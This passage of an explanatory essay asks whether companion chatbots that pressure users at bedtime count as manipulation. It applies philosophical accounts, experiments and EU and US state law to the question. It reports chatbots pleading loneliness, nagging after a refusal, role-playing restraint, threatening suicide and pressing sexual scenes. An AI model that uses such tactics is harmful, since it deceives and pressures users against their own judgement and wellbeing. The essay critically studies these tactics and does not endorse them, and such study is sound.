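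Yue and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 new instructions. Some asked for objectivity and respect for the user's autonomy, while others set goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek's score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36 with these goals and fell by 1.03 with the benign instructions. For GPT-5.4, the new instructions made almost no difference to how well the simulated user resisted. So a company's instructions can affect how much at least some models pressure people. This fits the differences between the companion apps, although it doesn't show what instructions those companies gave.

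In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them also saw labels that identified the chatbot's tactics as emotional, cognitive or social pressure and revealed what it might be trying to achieve. The beliefs of those who saw labels moved 78% less towards the hidden goal, and they rated the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical. It isn't clear how much of this came from naming the tactics, because the labels also exposed the goal. The experiment measured changes in belief, so it doesn't show whether a label would help someone who already knows that a companion chatbot is pleading and still finds it hard to leave.

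### When the user has already refused

Nagging is the tactic with the least evidence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) includes accounts from young users whose companion chatbots continued an intimate scene after they had plainly refused. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her companion that she didn't like how it turned every topic towards sex. They argued, but the chatbot kept doing it.

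Courts and regulators don't seem to have established how often this happens either. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai, but these are not findings about how often the apps pressure people. Chen and Hiniker describe a US order against Match Group, a dating company that used notifications such as "someone likes you" to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. That case concerned misleading messages about other people, not a chatbot's pleading.

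There also seems to be no reliable measurement of how often general assistants repeat a request that a user has turned down. Researchers should be able to make one by having a simulated user clearly refuse a suggestion, then counting how often the assistant makes it again over the next ten messages without adding a new reason. They could do the same with goodbyes. In the farewell audit, De Freitas and colleagues recorded only one reply to each goodbye, so nobody knows whether the companions they flagged would have let the user go after a second one.

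## How would each account classify a chatbot that pressures its user?

Suppose that Ana now spends many evenings talking to a companion app. At eleven o'clock on a work night, she types that she is going to bed. The companion might respond in any of these ways:

- *Lonely plea.* "I will be so lonely if you go."
- *Nagging.* Ana says clearly that she won't stay, and the companion asks her four more times without giving a new reason.
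- *Curiosity hook.* "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."
- *Role-played restraint.* The companion describes grabbing Ana by the arm and adds, "No, you're not going."
- *Real loss.* "If you log off now, you'll lose your 200-day streak." This is true, because the app resets the count at midnight unless she finishes the day's chapter of a story. Ana cares about the streak.
- *Deserved guilt.* "You promised your sister you'd finish her wedding speech tonight." Ana did promise, the companion has been helping her write the speech, and she feels as guilty as she ought to.

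De Freitas and colleagues collected the curiosity hook and the restraint from real apps. The other four are illustrations.

The table classifies each message under five accounts. The disjunctive column counts any trickery or pressure as manipulation, without Rudinow's condition about weakness. The verdicts in the carelessness column depend on whether the message is there to show Ana her reasons. The cluster column describes how closely each message resembles clear cases of manipulation.

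For brevity, the verdicts in the table are based on three assumptions: the companion feels nothing, its company has tuned it to keep people talking, and this tuning counts as trying to influence Ana. People could dispute each assumption, and some verdicts change without it.

| Message | Trickery | Mistake | Disjunctive | Carelessness | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely plea | Yes | Yes | Yes, as trickery | Yes | Close |
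| Nagging | No | Yes, if Ana stays against her own judgement | Yes, as pressure | Yes | Borderline |
| Curiosity hook | Usually | Usually | Usually, as trickery | Yes | Borderline |
| Role-played restraint | Only if it upsets her more than it should | Only if it upsets her too much or she stays against her own judgement | Yes, if she didn't ask for the role-play | Yes | Borderline, and also resembles coercion |
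| Real loss | No | Only if she stays against her own judgement | Yes, as pressure, if the company made the rule to hold people | Yes, because of the tuning | Distant |
| Deserved guilt | No | No | No | Yes, because of the tuning | Distant |

All five accounts treat the lonely plea as manipulation. They disagree most about the messages in which the companion tells the truth.

### Claims of feeling

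When Ben truthfully tells Ana that he will be sad if she leaves, he gives her a fact to consider. The same sentence from a companion chatbot that feels nothing is false. If Ana stays to keep the chatbot from being sad, she stays because of a false belief, as she did when Ben lied about Marta.

Many users know that a chatbot is software. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, one person answered the pleading companion with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". But someone can know this and still feel sorry for the companion. Similarly, the young woman whose companion threatened suicide knew it wasn't a real person and was frightened anyway. The trickery account covers unfitting emotions as well as false beliefs, so it can still apply to users who aren't fooled.

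The lonely plea arrives just as Ana is deciding whether to go to bed, and it works only if she acts as though someone needed her company. One could object that people also pity characters in films, and nobody accuses the director of tricking them. But a film-goer's pity doesn't change what they do after the film.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, state that AI systems cannot have mental states, emotions or bonds. They conclude that there is always a risk of deception when a chatbot builds trust by seeming to have them, and one of their examples is a chatbot that expresses emotional dependence on the user. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it is an open question whether such systems could feel anything. If they are right, nobody knows that the chatbot's expression of dependence is false.

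Even then, the plea would probably mislead Ana. A language model learns to write by predicting text by people, some of them lonely, so it could produce this sentence whether or not it felt anything. That makes the sentence poor evidence of loneliness. Companion apps also normally run the model only when there is a message to write, so even if it felt something while writing, it is hard to see how it could spend the night missing her.

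Under Noggle's 1996 theory, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals, so the company's beliefs also matter. A company that has no idea whether its system has feelings can't think Ana ought to be sure that it does. If the company uses the plea to make her sure, it is trying to give her more confidence than it thinks the evidence supports. That excess confidence is a faulty state of mind even if the belief is true.

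Now suppose a company built a companion that really did suffer whenever its users went to bed. The plea would be true, and Ana would have some reason to stay. But if the company had built it this way to keep customers talking, it would be using the companion's suffering to pressure Ana, without tricking her. So even if chatbots have feelings, their pleas could still be harmful.

The curiosity hook also suggests that the chatbot has something to share, when it may not. A chatbot generally writes its next message only after the user replies, so when the companion announces "one more thing", that thing usually doesn't exist yet. Some systems draft hidden notes first, which might contain it. The companion that offered to show its selfie had no camera or face, so it could not have taken one.

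El-Sayed and colleagues treat a promised reward as deceptive only if it never comes. This seems a fair test for the hook. If Ana replies and the companion reminds her to set the alarm she mentioned earlier, it has helped her. If it makes something up instead, it has drawn her attention to something that doesn't matter, which the trickery account also counts as a fault.

### What can a chatbot take away?

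Ben can put real pressure on Ana because he has things that she wants. He can stop calling her, ruin her evening or make a room full of friends groan. A companion chatbot has fewer ways to put pressure on its user.

The chatbot might threaten to stop talking to Ana. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) includes this among its examples of how an AI system might manipulate someone. But an app that makes money from long conversations has little reason to carry out the threat, and even if it did, Ana could probably start a new chat. A threat that the app won't carry out is a bluff, which makes it trickery.

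Peer pressure changes in a similar way. El-Sayed and colleagues say an AI system can't belong to anyone's peer group, so they use the term "social conformity pressure" instead. A chatbot might suggest that a user's friends would disapprove of her choice, or that most people would choose differently. Ben caused the groans when he called across the room, but the companion can only describe what others think. Ana learns something if that description is accurate, but if the companion knows nothing about her friends, it is making things up.

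When a companion chatbot role-plays restraining its user, the threat is empty because the chatbot has no body. In the experiment, people answered it with remarks such as "weirdo..." and "Are you threatening me?" If Ana set up a vampire romance and has been playing it all evening, the grab may just be part of the plot. Kenton and colleagues admit that their broad definition of manipulation covers jokes, plot twists and stories that play on emotions, and suggest that some of these might not count if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment.

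The grab is less innocent if Ana had stepped out of the story to say goodnight, because she then has to work out whether the refusal is still part of the game. Nothing will happen to her if she ignores it, so if it alarms her, her alarm is unfounded and the trickery account applies.

In all of these cases, Ana is mistaken in thinking that leaving has a downside, and the pressure would disappear if someone corrected her. Ben's sulking, by contrast, would still be unpleasant if Ana understood everything about it. The trickery account therefore probably explains a larger share of the pressure from chatbots than of the pressure from people.

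Politeness, which kept many participants in the experiment replying, is harder to classify. If the chatbot can't be offended, feeling awkward about leaving abruptly is misplaced. But a user may want to stay in the habit of being polite, and then the awkwardness comes from standards she has good reason to keep.

Some pressure remains even when the user has no false impressions, because nagging is tiresome whoever or whatever does it. Ana can close the app more easily than she could get past Ben at the door, though it may keep sending notifications to her phone. If she types one more reply while thinking she ought to be asleep, she acts against her own judgement, so the Mistake Account applies. The trickery account doesn't, unless the repetition has distorted how she sees the choice.

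A companion can also do something like sulking. Suppose it answers in single words for the rest of the week whenever Ana leaves early. She knows that nobody's feelings are hurt, but she pays for lively conversation and now loses some of it by leaving early. Because the loss is real, it works as emotional blackmail without any bluff. It may be easy to undo, since some apps let users delete a reply or ask for a different one, an option Gretel did not have with Hansel.

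The hardest pressure to escape comes from the company's own rules. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a "roach motel", a service that people struggle to cancel because the company has made cancelling slow and tiring. He points out that its victims are often fully aware of what is happening. The streak is a milder version, because the company could let Ana pause the count for a night but chooses not to.

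Losing the streak is a real loss, like Ben's month of silence. Suppose going to bed is worth 10 to Ana, staying up is worth 6, and losing the streak takes away 5. Going to bed then leaves her with only 5, so she does better to stay up and finish the chapter, and on the Mistake Account nobody has manipulated her. A defender of the account might reply that Ana is making a mistake, because a number in an app can't be worth that much. That may be right about some people's streaks, but people care about many kinds of records, and it is hard to say that they are all wrong to.

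The disjunctive account leads to a more natural classification, provided the company made the rule to keep people from leaving. The company is applying the pressure, and the companion's message only tells Ana about the rule, as a printed notice would. If she didn't know the rule, she would have reason to be grateful for the warning.

So the trickery account does better with companion chatbots than with people like Ben, but nagging, withheld conversation and rules like the one about the streak still count against it. Its advantage may also shrink, because an AI assistant that manages Ana's email or books her travel has more to withhold than a companion.

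### A true reminder

Making Ana feel deserved guilt would be manipulation only on the carelessness view. She owes her sister a speech, her guilt fits the facts, and staying to finish the speech would keep her promise. Most people would say Ben had been helpful if he had reminded her.

A promise creates an obligation only if it is made to someone who can be let down. Suppose the companion says instead, "You promised you'd stay with me until midnight." Ana did type that promise earlier in the evening. But if the companion has no feelings or plans that depend on her, she probably doesn't owe it anything, and the guilt she feels is excessive. The reminder would then be trickery even though it is true.

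Klenk uses the similar sentence "you promised to give it to me!" to show that we can't tell from the wording alone whether a message is manipulative, since the sentence could be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. He concludes that one probably also needs to know the motive behind a message or how it came about. This makes it hard for software to detect manipulation by scanning a chatbot's replies for manipulative phrases. A filter that blocked every mention of a promise would also block the useful reminder about the speech.

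On Klenk's view, the reminder about the speech is manipulative if the companion sends it because reminders keep people online, and not because it shows Ana a reason. The same words would be fine in a reminder Ana had set for herself. Suppose the companion reminds Ana of promises she can keep by staying in the app, but never of her promise to be asleep by eleven. Each reminder is true and gives her a real reason, but together they give her a slanted picture of what she owes people. Klenk's view helps explain why Ana could object even to reminders that are true and useful. A trickery theorist could also object to the pattern, as a deliberate omission of relevant facts, but would find nothing wrong with any single message.

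### How the categories entered AI research

Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote when large language models such as GPT-3 were new. They were interested in accidental harm from AI systems whose designers had specified the wrong goal. Their discussion of manipulation drew heavily on Noggle's survey of the philosophical literature. They adapted seven of the ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya, replacing Irving with a language model. They found problems with each of the accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, and, citing Rudinow, counted behavior as manipulative if it fit any one of them.

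On the resulting definition, a system's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of three reasons:

1. The message has bypassed her rational deliberation.
2. She has adopted a faulty mental state.
3. She is under pressure, because she faces a cost from the system if she doesn't do what it says.

They accepted that this may be too broad, but for safety reasons they preferred to know about all of these behaviours, even harmless ones.

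Three years later, El-Sayed and colleagues, including Kenton and Everitt, published a different definition. Under it, messages are manipulative if they exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to damage how a person makes decisions. It omits the earlier clause about pressure. One possible reason is that Daniel Susser, who co-wrote the theory of manipulation as hidden influence, also co-wrote this paper, which quotes that theory.

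El-Sayed and colleagues still include pressure in their list of manipulative strategies, which covers threats, guilt appeals and social conformity pressure. But a threat can be accurate and exploit no bias, so the list contains things that their definition leaves out. For example, the warning about the streak gives Ana a relevant fact, which fits their description of rational persuasion. The same difficulty led Noggle to revise his theory.

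Nagging is on Noggle's list of ten tactics, but it is not among the seven that Kenton and colleagues adapted, nor on the main list from El-Sayed and colleagues, which they describe as a starting point. Researchers tend to measure the tactics on their lists, which may be one reason there is so little evidence on chatbots that nag.

Klenk raises a common objection to definitions whose parts are joined by "or", arguing that Kenton and colleagues' definition inherits the faults of each part. He also objects on practical grounds that a remedy for one form of manipulation may do nothing about another. For example, a notice saying "This is an AI and has no feelings" might weaken the chatbot's plea that it is lonely, but it wouldn't stop the nagging or keep the user from losing the streak.

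Klenk takes this as a reason to look for a single criterion that covers every form. But even with one, designers would still have to fix each form separately, by removing the false claims of feeling, limiting the repeated requests and changing the rule about the streak. Klenk's practical objection therefore seems to support telling the forms apart more than giving up the "or".

### Pressure that nobody intended

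The table is based on the assumption that tuning a companion chatbot to keep people talking counts as trying to influence them, which is far from clear. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell how the replies they found had come about, and they leave open whether the designers know how common the replies are.

Noggle describes an algorithm that keeps whatever holds people's attention, and a system like that could arrive at such replies by itself. Klenk notes that some website owners already use such software. If a companion app used it on its replies to goodbyes, nobody would have written the lonely plea or tried to make Ana feel sorry for a machine.

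This is awkward for the trickery account, which requires an *attempt* to cause a faulty mental state, so without an attempt even the lonely plea isn't manipulation. Klenk thinks the 2020 version of Noggle's theory has the same problem. Noggle's 2025 definition, taken by itself, could cover a plea that nobody planned, because it requires only that the influence work by introducing a mistake.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pepp and colleagues (2022) allow that technologies can manipulate people in a looser sense, but hold that manipulation in the full sense requires intent. Sven Nyholm (2022) speaks instead of "manipulation-like" influences. On the first view, Ana can say that the app manipulated her, but in a looser sense than when she says it of Ben. On the second, she should say that it did something similar to manipulating her.

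These two descriptions agree about all the facts, so they differ less than they seem to. Neither settles how much of the usual objection to manipulation applies to a chatbot. The objection that manipulation causes harm still applies, since Ana is just as tired in the morning as if a person had pressured her, but the objection that it betrays her probably doesn't, because betrayal requires someone who knew better.

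On Klenk's view, the app manipulates Ana in the full sense. He argues that a system can have an aim without having intentions, because its parts have functions. The function of a video site's "watch next" button is to keep people watching. Likewise, the function of the lonely plea is to keep Ana in the conversation, not to show her reasons. So we can classify the app without finding out what its designers were thinking.

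Klenk himself sees a danger that this might make all generative AI manipulative. A plain language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it, and revealing reasons isn't obviously its function either. To find the cases that matter, he suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation.

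This test works well for the lonely plea, since a system that wanted Ana to see her reasons would have said goodnight. But such a system might also have sent the reminder about the speech, so the test would clear a message that Klenk's view condemns. To detect the slanted pattern of reminders, someone would have to compare messages from many evenings.

Kenton and colleagues also don't require intention. They require instead that the person's response benefit the system, as measured by the system's own objective, such as a higher reward in training. If the company rewards the companion for every extra minute Ana stays, her response to the lonely plea benefits the system, and the plea can be manipulation. If the companion grabs Ana's arm only because it is imitating possessive lovers in fiction, and it gains nothing in training when people stay, the grab is an error on this definition. The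 distinction makes sense for engineers, because the two problems need different fixes. But neither Ana nor a researcher who sees only the replies can tell which has happened.

Cohen's cluster account has the least trouble with missing intentions, because only four of his ten features concern the influencer's aims. If nobody has such aims, the lonely plea lacks those four features but still has others, such as getting into Ana's head and exploiting a vulnerability. It therefore still resembles the clear cases of manipulation, though less closely.

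People seem to notice the resemblance. After the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit. Other participants called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". One compared it to some former friends, and another to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her. This is weak evidence about unintended pressure, though, because the researchers had chosen the chatbot's farewell lines and the participants may have guessed this.

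How much the lack of intention matters also depends on how long it lasts. A company may be surprised to learn that its app pleads with people at bedtime. If the company then sees from the figures that the pleading keeps customers online, and leaves it in place, it has made a choice. It may still not want Ana to make a mistake or feel unfitting pity. But it wants her to stay and doesn't mind how the app gets her to, which is very close to the recklessness that Marcia Baron thinks is enough to make someone a manipulator.

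## Do rules for AI cover pressure that deceives nobody?

Whether a company may legally leave a pleading app unchanged depends on where Ana lives, how old she is, how much the pleading harms her, and whether the law treats open pressure as manipulation.

Nagging is a good test because it doesn't have to involve anything false. Suppose Ana's AI companion often reminds her that it is software and has no feelings. At eleven she says she is going to bed, and it asks her to stay for one more chapter of their story. She says no. It asks nine more times, and she gives in and stays up until one.

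### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

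The EU AI Act lists "manipulative" separately from "deceptive", so some manipulative techniques presumably deceive nobody. But it doesn't define either word. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* offer an interpretation, but it doesn't bind the courts.

The Commission says manipulative techniques influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make them easier to influence. Many, but not all, of these techniques are hidden. The Commission cites recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which extends the ban to techniques that people notice but may be unable to resist. The ban doesn't require the company to have intended the manipulation, so it could cover an AI companion that learned to nag by itself.

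Other passages in the guidelines are closer to the theory that manipulation is hidden influence. When the Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, it says that manipulation is covert "in most cases" and that the target's lack of awareness takes away her freedom of choice. It also calls the "primarily covert nature of the influence" a key element of Article 5(1)(a). The company's lawyers would rely on these passages, and Ana's would rely on recital 29.

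The recital may not be enough to cover Ana's case. She could have closed the app, and giving in to pressure she could have resisted is different from being unable to resist it.

It is also unclear whether the nagging impaired Ana's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says this requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Ana knows all of this, including that the companion will keep asking. If knowing this is enough, nagging can't impair her decision. But then recital 29 would achieve very little, because people who notice a technique and understand its effects are usually well informed too. The Commission also refers to "informed and autonomous decisions", which suggests that people must be able to act on what they know. On that reading, the condition would be close to Noggle's Mistake Account, since nagging could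 impair Ana's decision by getting her to act against her own judgement.

Ana's case would probably fail anyway, because two hours of lost sleep is hardly significant harm. The Commission says that short-term, reversible effects may be less significant unless they occur frequently, so nagging that kept her up every night for a year would be a stronger case. It also counts psychological harm, notes that such harm can build up over time, and lists insomnia as a possible result of addictive design.

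The guidelines contain two examples of companion apps. One uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could lead to harms as serious as suicidal behaviour. The other uses human-like features to keep users engaged, without causing serious harm or unhealthy dependency, and is outside the ban. The apps differ in how much harm they are likely to do, and neither example depends on whether the user has a false belief. So a companion that made Ana lose an hour of sleep would fall outside the ban whether it lied to her about being lonely or nagged her truthfully.

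Critics think the harm condition excludes too much. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent the damage done by months or years of conversations that each seem insignificant. He adds that a user can be harmed even if she knows she is talking to an AI.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report that a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that the significant-harm requirement often excludes psychological harm. The Commission's guidelines expressly include such harm, so the problem may be proving it. The Commission says that psychological harm is harder to measure.

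### Children and lonely adults

Article 5(1)(b) of the Act covers open pressure most clearly. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", if this distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative or deceptive technique, and nobody has to show that it impaired an informed decision. The Commission explains that these people are already less able to make such decisions and can't protect themselves as other adults might.

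Suppose Ana were twelve, and the companion's truthful nagging kept her up on school nights until her health suffered. Article 5(1)(b) could apply. The Commission gives the example of a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively, and says it exploits their "susceptibility to pressure" and lack of self-control. The children need not believe anything false.

Article 5(1)(b) is similar to Rudinow's idea that manipulators play on a supposed weakness, but it requires a real weakness from one of the listed sources, which don't include loneliness. The Commission says anyone can be lonely, so exploiting loneliness falls outside Article 5(1)(b), though Article 5(1)(a) may cover it. A lonely adult whose AI companion pleads with her therefore has to show that the pleading impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

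### Misleading or aggressive

EU consumer law is better suited to open pressure. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading or aggressive practices, which is close to the disjunctive account's view of manipulation as "trickery or pressure". The European Commission points out that the directive does not require significant harm. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision about a transaction.

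The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, and some of them deceive nobody. A trader may not explicitly tell a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer doesn't buy, so this kind of guilt trip is banned even when the claim is true. Traders also may not make persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media, except to enforce a contractual obligation where national law allows it.

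These rules are mainly about selling. If the companion kept pressing Ana to renew her subscription after she had refused, it might well break the rule on solicitations. Asking her to stay for another chapter would less clearly break it, since she isn't buying anything. The average consumer is also supposed to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and a company could argue that such a person would close the app.

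Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans "dark patterns", interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice. It lets the Commission issue guidance on specific practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, which is nagging in almost exactly the philosophers' sense. But the ban applies to online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, so it may not cover a private chat with an AI companion.

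BEUC finds in its report that the directive on unfair practices is too outdated to protect people well in digital settings. It wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to ban features designed to be addictive. Such a ban could cover the streak that Ana loses by going to bed, and nobody would have to prove that she was mistaken about its value.

### State laws on companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it requires companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, to have procedures for mental health crises, and to give minors special protection.

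Disclosure helps someone who falsely believes a chatbot is a person, but not Ana, whose companion tells her the truth. The law's other relevant rule requires companies to recommend a break every three hours to users they know are minors, which could help someone who has no false beliefs but has trouble stopping. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that California has no equivalent to the stronger bans on manipulative techniques in the Washington and Oregon laws.

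Those laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Oregon bars a companion from simulating emotional distress when a minor wants to end a chat. Washington has a longer list of "manipulative engagement techniques", which Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* summarises. Companies must try to prevent their companions from:

- prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship
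- praising a minor excessively
- mimicking a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end or limit a conversation
- encouraging a minor to withdraw from family or friends

IAPP's *A view from DC* mentions another item, asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". That is emotional blackmail, and the wording seems to cover it even if the companion really would end the relationship. The rule about prompting a minor to return also covers truthful messages. But the rule about farewells applies to simulated feelings, so it fits the false plea of loneliness better than honest nagging.

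The law also lists statements designed to discourage a minor from taking breaks or to suggest that the minor needs to return frequently. If Ana were a child, pressing her to stay for one more chapter would naturally fall under this item, even if the companion told her nothing false. A fear-of-missing-out message or a truthful warning about a streak might too. The list may not be complete, because Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* introduces it with "including". But a technique counts only if it causes the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. A companion that begged a child to stay would probably meet that condition, while one that kept offering another chapter might not.

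Hunton also reports that these duties apply only if the company knows a user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. If Ana is an adult, her companion has to remind her every three hours that it isn't human, but this law doesn't otherwise stop it from pleading and nagging.

Idaho and Nebraska also passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Most of that year's bills require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Legislators have so far agreed more readily on keeping users from mistaking a chatbot for a person than on limiting pressure.

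### What AI companies ask of their own models

Companies can also forbid pressure in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to create false impressions or exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to their emotions or self-interest only in ways that are accurate and relevant.

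A truthful reminder that Ana promised to finish her sister's speech would pass all of these tests, and perhaps a warning about her streak would too. But under the constitution, Claude also should not try to maximise engagement or reliance for their own sake, and people should come back to it because it is useful to them, not out of compulsion. This covers open nagging better than the honesty rules do, because it concerns the purpose of the influence. Klenk's account of manipulation has a similar advantage.

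OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counts psychological manipulation as a form of steering. It also asks them to support users' relationships with other people. That instruction may matter more in Ana's case, because her companion might not be pursuing an agenda of its own if the company that runs the app told it to keep her talking.

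These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but don't guarantee that behavior. They also don't bind companion apps built on other companies' models.

### A right against manipulation

Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation, which could protect adults as well as children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies it to artificial intelligence, social pressure and "sludge", among other things. Sludge means deliberately making something difficult so that people won't do it. A company can impose it without deceiving anyone, for example by making customers phone during office hours to cancel a subscription.

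Sunstein doubts that a single definition can cover all manipulation. He offers two quite different accounts, and says the definitions in his first chapter are meant to capture a set of important cases. One test case is a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in fees. A law could deal with the hotel fairly easily, but a law against the father who presses his adult child to visit would be much harder to justify, even if he is manipulating her. Sunstein's example of a social media platform that uses AI to maximise engagement and seems to addict some teenagers falls between these two cases.

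Sunstein's approach lets a legislature ignore the father without having to decide that he isn't manipulating anyone. But the law's description of the cases it does cover still matters. The encyclopedia links some of Sunstein's earlier work to the view that manipulators introduce an objectively faulty mental state. A right based only on that view would protect Ana from false pleas and excessive guilt, but not from open nagging. Sunstein's inclusion of sludge and social pressure suggests a broader view. Sunstein also describes coercion as usually "transparent and blunt". Nagging is just as transparent but much less forceful, so a law that covered only trickery and coercion would miss it.

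### Rules without a definition

Current rules seem to rest on different ideas of manipulation, which helps explain what each one misses.

| Rule | Closest idea of manipulation | Main gap for open pressure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Hidden influence, extended to influence that people can't resist | Pressure that an adult could resist, or that does little harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Playing on a weakness | Lonely adults, and pressure that does little harm |
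| EU law on unfair commercial practices | Trickery or pressure | Pressure that isn't about a sale, perhaps |
| California's law | A false belief that the chatbot is human | Nearly all pressure |
| Washington's law | A list of tactics | Adults, and perhaps nagging that doesn't prolong an emotional relationship |
| Anthropic's constitution | Trickery, exploited weakness, or seeking engagement for its own sake | No guarantee that the model will comply |

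Sophie Gibert and Anne Barnhill would say that lawmakers don't need to settle which of these ideas is correct. They could start, as Barnhill suggests, from Ana's complaint that the companion kept asking after she had refused. A rule could let a chatbot reply once after a user says goodbye but forbid it to ask her to stay. A company could follow that rule, and a regulator could test compliance with a few hundred scripted farewells, without either having to decide what manipulation is.

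Washington's list works in much this way, but arguments about definitions continue. Reason Foundation's testimony to the legislature, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), complained that the bill was too vague to comply with and asked for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements" based on concrete product features. "Excessive praise" is nearly as hard to measure as manipulation, so this critic wants something close to what Barnhill recommends.

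Precise rules are also easier to get around. A company forbidden to ask Ana to stay could have its companion say "one more thing" instead, and the software that tries out different replies might find a tactic that nobody had thought to ban. Legislators who expect this will want a general term that covers new tactics, and will probably choose "manipulative". Courts will then have to decide whether the term includes pressure that deceives nobody. A law could avoid much of that argument by saying that it does. The directive on unfair practices in effect does this by banning aggressive practices as well as misleading ones.
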